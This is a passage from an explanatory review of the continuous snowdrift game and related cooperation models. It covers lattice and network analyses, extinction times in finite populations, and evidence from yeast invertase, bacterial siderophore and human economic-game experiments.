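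In the continuous snowdrift game, individuals that invest slightly more now spread if 1.25B′(2x) exceeds C′(x), where the prime denotes a slope. With random meetings, B′(2x) alone would have to exceed C′(x). The extra quarter comes from the benefit to neighbours, some of whom carry the same variant. Doebeli and Hauert connect this effect to Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours helping relatives if the benefit, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the cost. On a lattice, the average relatedness between a rare cooperator and its neighbours is about 1/k.

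The conditions for branching with quadratic curves also change:

| | Condition for branching | Range of c2 when b2 = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Random meetings | 2b2 < c2 < b2 | −0.5 to −0.25 |
| Four neighbours, weak selection | 2.5b2 < c2 < 1.875b2 | −0.625 to −0.469 |

The range is narrower on the lattice, and the cost curve has to level off more sharply. A variant that invests more than the residents often has a neighbour that does the same, so together they reach the flatter part of the benefit curve sooner. This makes it harder for extreme investors to do better than the rest.

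When the drivers with c2 = −0.4 meet at random, their investment rises to 0.25 and then branches. On the lattice, it rises to 0.61 and the population stays uniform. The drivers with c2 = −0.6 stop digging altogether when they meet at random, but on the lattice their investment reaches 0.75 and branches there.

The higher investments depend on death–birth updating. Under birth–death updating, a player reproduces and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. In Hauert's results for that rule, the small-step theory makes the same predictions as for random meetings, except that it predicts less branching.

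### When steps are not small

Simulations of the snowdrift game largely agreed with the small-step theory at weak and moderate selection, but at a selection strength of 100, high and low investors coexisted over a much wider range of payoffs. Hauert gives four examples with b2 = −0.25 and c1 = 2. The numerical resting and repelling points in the table follow from the formulas above.

| b1 | c2 | Random meetings, small steps | Lattice, small-step theory | Lattice simulation, steps of about 0.01 |
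|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | −0.6 | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 | High and low investors coexist |
| 1.65 | −0.625 | Falls to 0 | Rises to 1 | High and low investors coexist |
| 1.9 | −0.3 | Falls to 0 | Settles at 0.58 | High and low investors coexist |
| 1.5 | −0.72 | Falls to 0 | Goes to 0 or 1, from either side of 0.66 | High and low investors coexist |

In the first game, variants that invest slightly more than the residents fail, but variants that invest much more can invade when the residents invest little. Stronger selection narrows the gap between the residents' investment and the lowest investment at which such a variant succeeds. One unusually large mutation can then cross the gap, as can several ordinary ones in sequence if they occur before selection removes the intermediate variants. In the second game, the large mutations that succeed are those that lower investment, and in the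 fourth they can either raise or lower it.

Hauert tested this explanation by reducing the typical mutation size from 0.01 to 0.0001. The first, second and fourth games then behaved as the small-step theory predicts. The third still split, although much more slowly, even with mutations of one millionth and a selection strength of 800. In that game, strong selection lets higher investors invade a population at the supposedly stable point, so the split does not depend on large mutations.

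Whether a mutation is "small" depends on the strength of selection. In a linear game, payoff differences are proportional to differences in investment, so with the exponential birth rate described above, a mutation of 0.01 at selection strength 100 has the same effect on birth rates as a mutation of 1 at strength 1. Under strong selection, a mutation can be too large for the theory even if it is small relative to the whole range of investments.

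A linear continuous prisoner's dilemma shows the same effect. At a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.3, the small-step theory predicts that investment on the lattice will fall to zero, because the ratio exceeds the limit of 1/k, or 0.25. But in the simulation with a selection strength of 100, high and low investors coexisted whatever the initial arrangement.

Hauert and Doebeli conclude that under strong selection, populations diversify more readily when individuals interact with neighbours than when they meet at random. However, the four snowdrift examples are weak evidence about the classical mixture. In three of them, full cooperators among cheaters earn less than the cheaters do, so the payoffs between these two extremes are those of a prisoner's dilemma. In the remaining example, the second, n̂ is only 5%. The lattice therefore creates lasting mixtures where random meetings would leave few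 cooperators or none. The examples don't test whether it protects a mixture that random meetings would already maintain.

In well-mixed populations too, some stable mixtures can start only with a large mutation. On the lattice, strong selection makes the necessary mutation smaller.

### Public goods on a network

Luo and colleagues extended the lattice analysis to groups. Each player belongs to five groups of five, one centred on itself and one on each of its four neighbours. With linear costs, players who invest slightly more than the others spread if 1.4B′(5x) exceeds C′(x), whereas in randomly formed groups B′(5x) must exceed C′(x).

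If the benefit is also linear, investment rises to the maximum when the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds 25/7, or about 3.6, and otherwise falls to zero. In random groups of five, the ratio would have to exceed 5 for investment to rise.

A benefit that levels off can produce a stable intermediate investment. In one example, the population settles at an investment of 0.53. The same curves would give 0.46 in random groups, so interaction with neighbours raises investment a little.

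The third benefit curve is S-shaped and steepest at a threshold of total investment. The table applies their formulas to groups of five, where total investment can be at most 5. The ratio of maximum benefit to unit cost is 2, and the steepness parameter is 5, as in their example.

| Threshold | Resting or repelling points | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Stable at 0.16 | Everyone invests 0.16 |
| 2.5 | Repelling at 0.40, stable at 0.60 | Falls to 0 from below 0.40, otherwise settles at 0.60 |
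| 5 | Repelling at 0.90 | Falls to 0 from below 0.90, otherwise rises to 1 |

A few small contributions are enough to make investment worthwhile when the threshold is low, but if reaching it takes a full contribution from everybody, investment is worthwhile only when the others already invest nearly everything.

Luo and colleagues checked these predictions by simulating 10,000 players on a 100 × 100 lattice for 10,000 generations. Mutations occurred with probability 0.01 and had a standard deviation of 0.01. Investments in each run started close together, also with a standard deviation of 0.01. The populations evolved as predicted.

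None of these games branches in the small-step theory, for the same reason as in randomly formed groups with linear costs.

This may not hold under stronger selection, since the invasion plots of Luo and colleagues use a selection strength of 1. Hauert describes a continuous prisoner's dilemma that also has linear costs and a benefit that levels off. At strength 1, all players on the lattice settled at an investment of about 1.05, but at strength 10 the population split.

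### How long before chance removes a type?

In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates either the cooperators or the cheaters unless mutation can bring them back. In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, Antal and Scheuring calculated how long this takes. At each step of their model, a player chosen with probability proportional to its fitness reproduces, and its offspring replaces a random player. In a population of N players, N steps make roughly one generation.

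For two strategies that coexist in an infinite population, the number of steps grows roughly as

√N · K^N.

K is greater than 1 and depends on the payoffs. If cooperators are the type that chance removes more easily, then

ln K = ∫₀^n̂ ln(w_C/w_D) dn,

where w_C and w_D are the average fitnesses of cooperators and cheaters. The integral adds up the advantage that cooperators have at every share below n̂, since luck has to overcome all of it to eliminate them. If cheaters are easier to lose, the corresponding integral runs from n̂ to 1, with the ratio reversed.

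Antal and Scheuring measure the time from a single newcomer's arrival to its complete takeover. A large population spends most of that time near n̂, so the time an established mixture takes to lose a type grows at the same exponential rate.

For the drivers, suppose that fitness is 1 plus the payoff. Then K is about 1.029, and the full calculation gives these average times before the mixture loses one type:

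| Population size | Approximate time before one type disappears |
|---|---|
| 100 | 200 generations |
| 200 | 2,000 generations |
| 500 | More than 5 million generations |

Cooperators, at one third of the population, are usually the type that disappears. A larger baseline fitness would make payoffs matter less and shorten all these times. In a population of 10,000, the size used in most simulations, chance would practically never remove either type of driver.

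Two strategies with identical payoffs have no such protection. In a population of N, a newcomer that takes over by luck alone needs N(N − 1) steps on average, or 99 generations when N is 100. Mixtures in which rare types have only a slight advantage can be even less durable. In one family of games, Antal and Scheuring found that small populations lost one of the two strategies sooner than they would have if the payoffs had been identical, although the time still grew exponentially in larger populations.

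Local interaction may slow the process. Hauert notes that a mutant generally takes longer to take over a structured population because its offspring can reach fewer sites. His point applies to fixed fitness values, so it can't be used to estimate the delay in snowdrift games directly.

### Why small populations may not split

Two types that have only just branched are much more likely to lose one of the pair by chance than full cooperators and cheaters are. If the types invest x1 and x2, the advantage of being rare is proportional to (x1 − x2)², so at a gap of 0.2 it is only 4% of its value at a gap of 1. With similar shares and baseline fitness, the population must then be about 25 times as large to have the same exponential protection against chance loss.

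Chance can also prevent branching from starting. Wakano and Iwasa (2013) point out that random drift, meaning chance changes in a population, reduces variation and so slows selection. Branching needs variation because an extreme investor's advantage depends on how far its investment is from x̂.

A rough calculation shows how population size enters. Let V be the variance of investments around a branching point, μ the probability of mutation and σ its standard deviation. Assume that investments follow a bell curve, that payoff differences equal relative differences in offspring number, and that luck alone otherwise determines who leaves offspring. The change in V per generation is then about

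μσ² + 2(b2 − c2)V² − V/N.

Mutation adds variation at a steady rate, selection adds it in proportion to V², and drift removes it in proportion to V/N. While V is small, the selection term is very small, so drift can balance mutation and hold the population together. No such balance exists when N exceeds

1/√(8(b2 − c2)μσ²).

In Doebeli and Hauert's branching game, b2 − c2 is 0.2, μ is 0.01 and σ is 0.005, so this threshold is about 1,600 players, well below their population of 10,000. With 500 players, the standard deviation of investments would usually stay near 0.011, and the population would split only if chance first raised the standard deviation to about 0.07. The exact numbers depend on the updating rule.

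Débarre and Otto (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics of a quantitative trait in a finite asexual population*, describe earlier work that drew the same division, with branching certain above a threshold population size and uncertain below it. Claessen, de Roos and colleagues (2007), in *Delayed evolutionary branching in small populations*, studied how population size affects branching outside cooperation, in consumers that evolve to divide their time between two habitats.

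Johnson, Altrock and Kimmel (2021), in *Two-dimensional adaptive dynamics of evolutionary public goods games*, found both delayed branching and later extinction in a model where two traits evolve: how much of a public good players produce and how many neighbours they share it with. The model takes its updating rule and its mutation settings for production from the 2004 snowdrift simulations, but its benefit and cost curves are both S-shaped.

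In six runs with identical settings and 1,000 players, every population split into high and low producers, but at different times. Populations of 150 also split consistently, though one type sometimes died out by chance afterwards. A small population in this model can also fail to split if its neighbourhoods shrink too far first. Players then produce mostly for themselves, and everyone evolves to full production.

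### Loss by chance and loss by merging

When chance removes a type, the survivors' investment at first stays the same. Among the drivers, for example, chance could remove the cooperators, who invest 1, and leave only players who invest nothing. Small mutations can then rebuild the mixture if c2 is −0.4, but not if it is −0.6.

When the two types merge, by contrast, selection changes the investments themselves, even in an infinite population. If one type dies out early, the survivors still evolve to the intermediate investment.

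A larger population makes chance less likely to eliminate one of the coexisting types, but it also produces more variants, which speeds up merging as long as variants are rare. As merging types approach each other, the advantage of being rare shrinks with the square of the gap between them, so in a finite population chance may remove one type shortly before the two would have met.

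## What do microbes and people show?

Experiments with yeast and bacteria show that cooperators and cheaters can persist together, and yeast also provides good evidence of snowdrift payoffs. There is much less evidence on whether such mixtures withstand gradual changes in investment. These are three separate claims, and each needs its own test:

- Both types persist. Researchers can check this by following a population and counting each type.
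- The payoffs have the snowdrift form. To show this, researchers have to start once with few cooperators and once with few cheaters, and find that the rare type increases both times.
- The mixture withstands gradual change. Players with intermediate investments have to compete with both established types and lose, which in the quadratic game happens when b2 is greater than c2.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. Cheaters and cooperators can coexist without snowdrift payoffs, for example when mutation keeps supplying cheaters. The two strategies can also merge into one even when the payoffs are those of a snowdrift game.

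### Yeast that leaks sugar

Baker's yeast lives on sucrose by making invertase, an enzyme that splits it into the simpler sugars glucose and fructose. The reaction takes place near the cell wall, and a cell captures only about 1% of the simple sugar it produces, according to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*. The rest diffuses away and feeds other cells, including any that make no invertase.

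Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009) grew normal yeast together with a strain they had created that makes no invertase. In most cases, the two strains reached an equilibrium at which both survived. *Games microbes play*, a talk about these experiments, reports that each strain outperformed the other when it was rare, even in well-mixed culture. This supports the claims that the types persist and that the payoffs have the snowdrift form. Gore and colleagues could also alter the outcome by changing the cost of making invertase or the amount of glucose in the medium. Added glucose feeds both strains, so a cell gains less by making its own.

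According to the talk, producers and cheaters coexist because the benefit of sugar is not proportional to its amount. Suppose, for illustration, that a cell's growth is the square root of the sugar it can get, and that each cell can get 1 unit when all cells make invertase. A producer always gets 0.01 units more than a cheater. This extra sugar raises its growth by 0.021 when 5% of cells are producers, by 0.010 when 25% are, and by 0.005 when 90% are. If making invertase reduces growth by 0.010, the population settles at about 25% producers.

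The coexistence in this example reveals little about gradual change. A cell that makes half the usual invertase could invade the mixture if making that half cost less than 50.25% as much as making the full amount. The corresponding figure for the drivers in the snowdrift was 59%. A driver's own digging is a large part of the pair's total, but a yeast cell's own invertase barely changes how much sugar it gets, so the yeast's benefit curve is almost straight over that small range. Whether half-producers succeed therefore depends almost entirely on the cost curve. If every cell that makes any invertase had a start-up cost of about 1% of the cost of full production, no intermediate producer could invade.

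With no start-up cost and a linear cost curve, half-producers would have a growth-rate advantage of only about one part in 20,000. An experiment lasting a few weeks could not detect merging that slow. Competing full producers against non-producers doesn't measure the cost curve either.

Normal yeast also adjusts its invertase production to conditions, whereas each player in the continuous snowdrift game has a fixed investment x. Glucose represses the gene for invertase, so normal cells cooperate mainly when they compete with cheaters and sugar is scarce. *Games microbes play* describes this as the optimal strategy for a snowdrift game. A cell that makes an intermediate amount of invertase may therefore be a normal cell responding to a moderate amount of glucose, and a mutation may change how strongly a cell responds to glucose rather than how much invertase it can make.

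About a tenth of wild yeast strains secrete no invertase, according to Meadows (2010), in *The Upside of Slackers*. This shows that producers and cheats both exist in nature, but not that they coexist in the same place. Meadows also describes how a mixture of the two yielded more yeast than producers alone, a result that MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) set out to explain in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*. Under the road-clearing payoffs, a mixture cannot outperform cooperators alone, because S + T only equals 2R, so these payoffs are a poor guide to how productive a yeast population will be.

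*Games microbes play* also disagrees with the lattice models of the snowdrift game, in which local interaction often reduces cooperation. In the yeast experiments, spatial structure always helped cooperators.

### Bacteria whose game changes

When food runs low, the bacterium *Escherichia coli* normally stops multiplying and puts its resources into survival, but mutants with a weakened version of the gene *rpoS* keep growing. In *Spatial Structure Facilitates Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Hol, Galajda and colleagues (2013) treated the normal bacteria as cooperators and the mutants as cheaters. In pure cultures, the mutants were denser than the normal cells after one day. By the fourth day, many of the mutants had died, while the normal culture had kept its numbers.

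Hol and colleagues then mixed the two types in shaken flasks, starting with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% mutants. They followed three cultures of each kind for about a week. From the changes in the mutants' share, they estimated how fast a rare mutant would spread among normal cells, which gives T − R, and how a rare normal cell would fare among mutants, which gives S − P. The signs of these differences changed as the food ran out:

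| Time | Mutants' share where they started rare | Mutants' share where they started common | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Falls | Rises | Stag hunt |
| After the first day | Rises | Rises | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Days 3 and 4 | Rises | Stays about the same | On the border with snowdrift |
| From day 5 | Rises | Rises | Prisoner's dilemma |

The payoffs in this experiment did not fit the snowdrift game, except perhaps for a short time. If the researchers had sampled only on days 3 and 4, they could have mistaken a temporary mixture for a lasting one. By the end, the mutants were gaining in every flask, and Hol and colleagues expected the normal cells to die out eventually.

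The two types did coexist in tiny chambers etched into silicon. Each of 20 devices had 85 connected chambers, and the experiments ran for up to five and a half days. The mutants' share varied widely between chambers but stayed near one half across each device. The result was the same in devices with one large chamber of equal total volume, where the bacteria formed their own clusters.

However, the estimated payoff differences in the small chambers were close to zero, so neither type had a measurable advantage when rare. Each device had also started with equal numbers of the two types, and with neither favored, their shares stayed equal. The experiment is evidence that both types can persist together for several days without snowdrift payoffs, but it does not show that their shares would return to equality after a disturbance.

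Nor could the experiments test gradual change. Hol and colleagues kept them short so that new *rpoS* mutants would not arise.

### Iron scavengers that evolve

*Pseudomonas* bacteria are better suited to observing changes in investment. They release siderophores, molecules that bind scarce iron so that cells can take it up. The main one, pyoverdine, also helps other cells that have a matching receptor. A cell can make a lot of pyoverdine, a little or none, and researchers have followed its production over hundreds of generations.

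Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues (2017), in *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron*, found strains that made little or no pyoverdine alongside other *Pseudomonas* in many soil and pond communities. But the producers made different kinds of pyoverdine, and a non-producer could exploit only those that matched its receptors. A strain may therefore cheat one neighbour and get nothing from another. Different levels of production can thus persist in nature, but differences in receptors may explain this as well as the shapes of the cost and benefit curves do.

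Cheats arise spontaneously in the laboratory. In *Wider Access to Genotypic Space Facilitates Loss of Cooperation*, populations of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* evolved for 30 days, or about 200 generations. Cheats arose earlier, spread faster and became more common in populations with a high mutation rate. The researchers identified cheats by picking white colonies, because pyoverdine makes colonies green. This works well for finding cells that have stopped making pyoverdine, but could easily miss a cell that makes slightly less.

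*Adaptation to public goods cheats in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* reports another experiment, in which producers evolved either alone or in populations that began with 90% cheats. Producers that had evolved with cheats did better in the presence of cheats than those that had evolved alone. However, the researchers had made the cheats by deleting genes needed to make siderophores. Such cheats cannot evolve to produce a little, so they cannot move towards the producers as the merging model requires. The enzyme-production model in which cheaters keep producers alive has the same limitation.

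*The path to re-evolve cooperation is constrained in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* has the most relevant starting point, because its strains already produced an intermediate amount of pyoverdine. One made 17% to 29% as much as the normal strain, and the other 60% to 83%, depending on the growth conditions. Each evolved separately for about 200 generations in six environments. The researchers then tested 720 clones, of which 5 made considerably more pyoverdine than before and 29 made much less or none.

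About 95% of the clones showed no large change in production, and most of the rest had moved towards zero. Production therefore neither converged on a new level nor split into high and low. The shift towards zero may mean that selection favoured lower production, but random mutations are also more likely to break a gene than to repair it. The experiment lasted 200 generations, far fewer than the 15,000 or more in the branching simulations.

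Production can also increase through evolution. In *Copper selects for siderophore-mediated virulence in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, bacteria exposed to copper evolved to make more pyoverdine, and those exposed for twelve days made more than those exposed for two. The researchers measured production after a day without copper, so the bacteria were not just responding to the metal. This shows that selection can change average investment, but the study did not test a mixture of cooperators and cheaters.

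*P. aeruginosa* cells have to coordinate the release of shared enzymes to feed on the protein casein. *Identification of PilD mutants reveals the iterative social evolution in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* describes how mutants that had lost this coordination arose from normal cells. Some of their descendants partly restored it, and a later mutant then reduced it again. Cooperators and cheaters thus kept arising from each other, with no sign of two lineages steadily converging or diverging.

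In some settings, producers lose to cheaters. Pyoverdine production has repeatedly disappeared during long lung infections in people with cystic fibrosis, and *Privatisation rescues function following loss of cooperation* identifies cheating as a major cause. Late in the infection, the bacteria often increase their use of another iron-uptake system. Players in the continuous snowdrift game have no such alternative, because they can only change how much they invest in the same shared product.

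### Students who choose all or nothing

Experiments with people usually set the payoffs in advance, so they test how people respond to a snowdrift game rather than whether real situations have that form. Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues (2007), in *Human cooperation in social dilemmas*, had 96 students in Lausanne play either a snowdrift game or a prisoner's dilemma. Each student played 12 rounds with the same anonymous partner and could only cooperate or cheat. The payoffs were:

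| | T | R | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift game | 300 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 400 | 300 | −100 | 0 |

Students cooperated 48% of the time in the snowdrift game and 29% in the prisoner's dilemma. The equilibrium cooperation rate for players who meet only once is 50% in this snowdrift game and zero in the prisoner's dilemma.

There are reasons to doubt that the evolutionary model explains the 48%, even though it looks like a close match. The students met the same partner repeatedly, which gave them a reason to reward or punish earlier choices. They also cooperated far more in the prisoner's dilemma than the one-off model predicts, so something else was influencing them. Kümmerli and colleagues classified a fifth of the players as using something like tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, and a third as using a rule that repeats a successful choice and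 changes an unsuccessful one. Many students therefore switched between cooperating and cheating, so the 48% does not mean that half were cooperators and half were cheaters.

Punishment can also change how people play the game. Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013), in *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly*, found that severe punishment clearly outperformed mild punishment only when cooperation was very unlikely without punishment.

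Neither experiment provides evidence about gradual change in investment. *Why humans might help strangers* notes that most theory and laboratory work on human cooperation assumes a prisoner's dilemma in which benefits rise in proportion to investment. When the benefit and cost curves are both straight, they have no curvature to compare.

### Graded contributions in Honduras

Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, recruited 2,591 adults from 134 villages in rural Honduras. They played ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five. In each round, players received 12 lempiras, about a quarter of a typical day's cash income, and chose how much of it to contribute. The researchers doubled the total contributions and divided them equally among the five players.

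A player who contributed one lempira therefore got back 0.4. Contributing nothing earned the most money whatever the others did, so the payoffs were those of a continuous prisoner's dilemma, not a snowdrift game.

The average contribution fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, while the variation between players rose by nearly 25%. Papamichalis and colleagues describe a split into low and high contributors that became visible after the third round. They fitted a statistical model with two hidden states, in which players contributed an average of about 4.1 lempiras in one state and 9.1 in the other, and rarely switched between them.

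The divergence was mainly between individuals, although the title refers to groups. In an analysis that accounted for players' backgrounds and the previous round's contributions, the variance in baseline contributions was 4.46 between players, 0.33 between villages and zero between groups. However, villages were much more likely to finish with high contributions if at least 60% of players initially contributed more than about 5.75 lempiras.

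Individual behaviour was also less fixed than "durable paths" suggests. About 43% of players switched between low and high contributions at least twice in ten rounds, and another 10% switched once. The statistical model treats many of these switches as noise around a lasting state. That may be right, but ten rounds are too few to establish that the states would last.

Several details do not fit evolutionary branching:

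- Players who contributed less than 5.75 lempiras tended to increase their contributions, and those who contributed more tended to reduce them. In a branching population, high and low investors would move further apart.
- The number who gave 4 to 7 lempiras stayed fairly steady, so the middle did not empty.
- The number who gave everything hardly changed, from 223 to 227, while those who gave nothing rose from 165 to 224. Most of the movement was downwards.

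Papamichalis and colleagues propose a branching model in which players enjoy giving but dislike contributing the same amount as everybody else. Branching requires this dislike to be strong enough. For a player with the median estimated taste for giving, their formula puts the threshold at about 0.055. They estimate that this dislike is near zero for most players and below 0.1 for about 96%. When they repeated the estimate with two other assumptions about the enjoyment of giving, it was zero for everyone. Their estimates therefore give little support to their explanation of the split.

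Nearly half the players were conditional cooperators, who gave more after others had given more. These players adjusted their investment by a rule, as yeast does when it responds to glucose. In a model where each player has a fixed investment x, one person's responses in different rounds would count as different strategies.

### How to measure the curves

A direct test needs at least one intermediate type. For yeast, researchers could build strains that make none, half or all of the usual amount of invertase, regardless of how much glucose is present. Growing each strain separately with plenty of glucose would show how much making the enzyme slows growth. Supplying non-producers with different amounts of sugar would give the benefit curve, and the fraction of sugar that a cell keeps would show how far its own production moves it along that curve.

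The researchers could then let full producers and non-producers settle into a mixture and add a few half-producers. In the quadratic game, a half-producer's advantage over the average is (c2 − b2)/4, so a single competition is enough to measure the difference between the curvatures. Testing several intermediate strains would be better, because with other curves a mixture can resist half-producers but still be invaded by cells that make 90% of the full amount.

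The *Pseudomonas* strains that make less pyoverdine could serve the same purpose if researchers added them to an established mixture of normal cells and non-producers instead of letting them evolve alone. At least one of these strains has a mutation in a regulatory gene, which may affect more than pyoverdine, so researchers would first have to check that the strains grow equally well when pyoverdine is not needed.

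With people, the experimenter can choose the curves. The snowdrift payoffs that Kümmerli and colleagues used imply a full contribution cost of 200. A quadratic benefit curve then allows a third choice, contributing half, and the experimenter can vary its cost without changing the original game:

| Player's choice | Partner contributes nothing | Partner contributes half | Partner contributes fully |
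|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 175 | 300 |
| Half, at a cost of 100 | 75 | 200 | 275 |
| Half, at a cost of 140 | 35 | 160 | 235 |
| Full | 100 | 175 | 200 |

In a mixture of equal numbers of cooperators and cheaters, both earn 150 on average. A player who contributes half earns 175 if that costs 100, but only 135 if it costs 140, so the theory predicts that half-contributions will take over in the first case and die out in the second. Players would need a new random partner each round, so that they could not reward or punish a partner's earlier choices. They would also need to see what others chose and earned, because the theory assumes that people copy those who do better.
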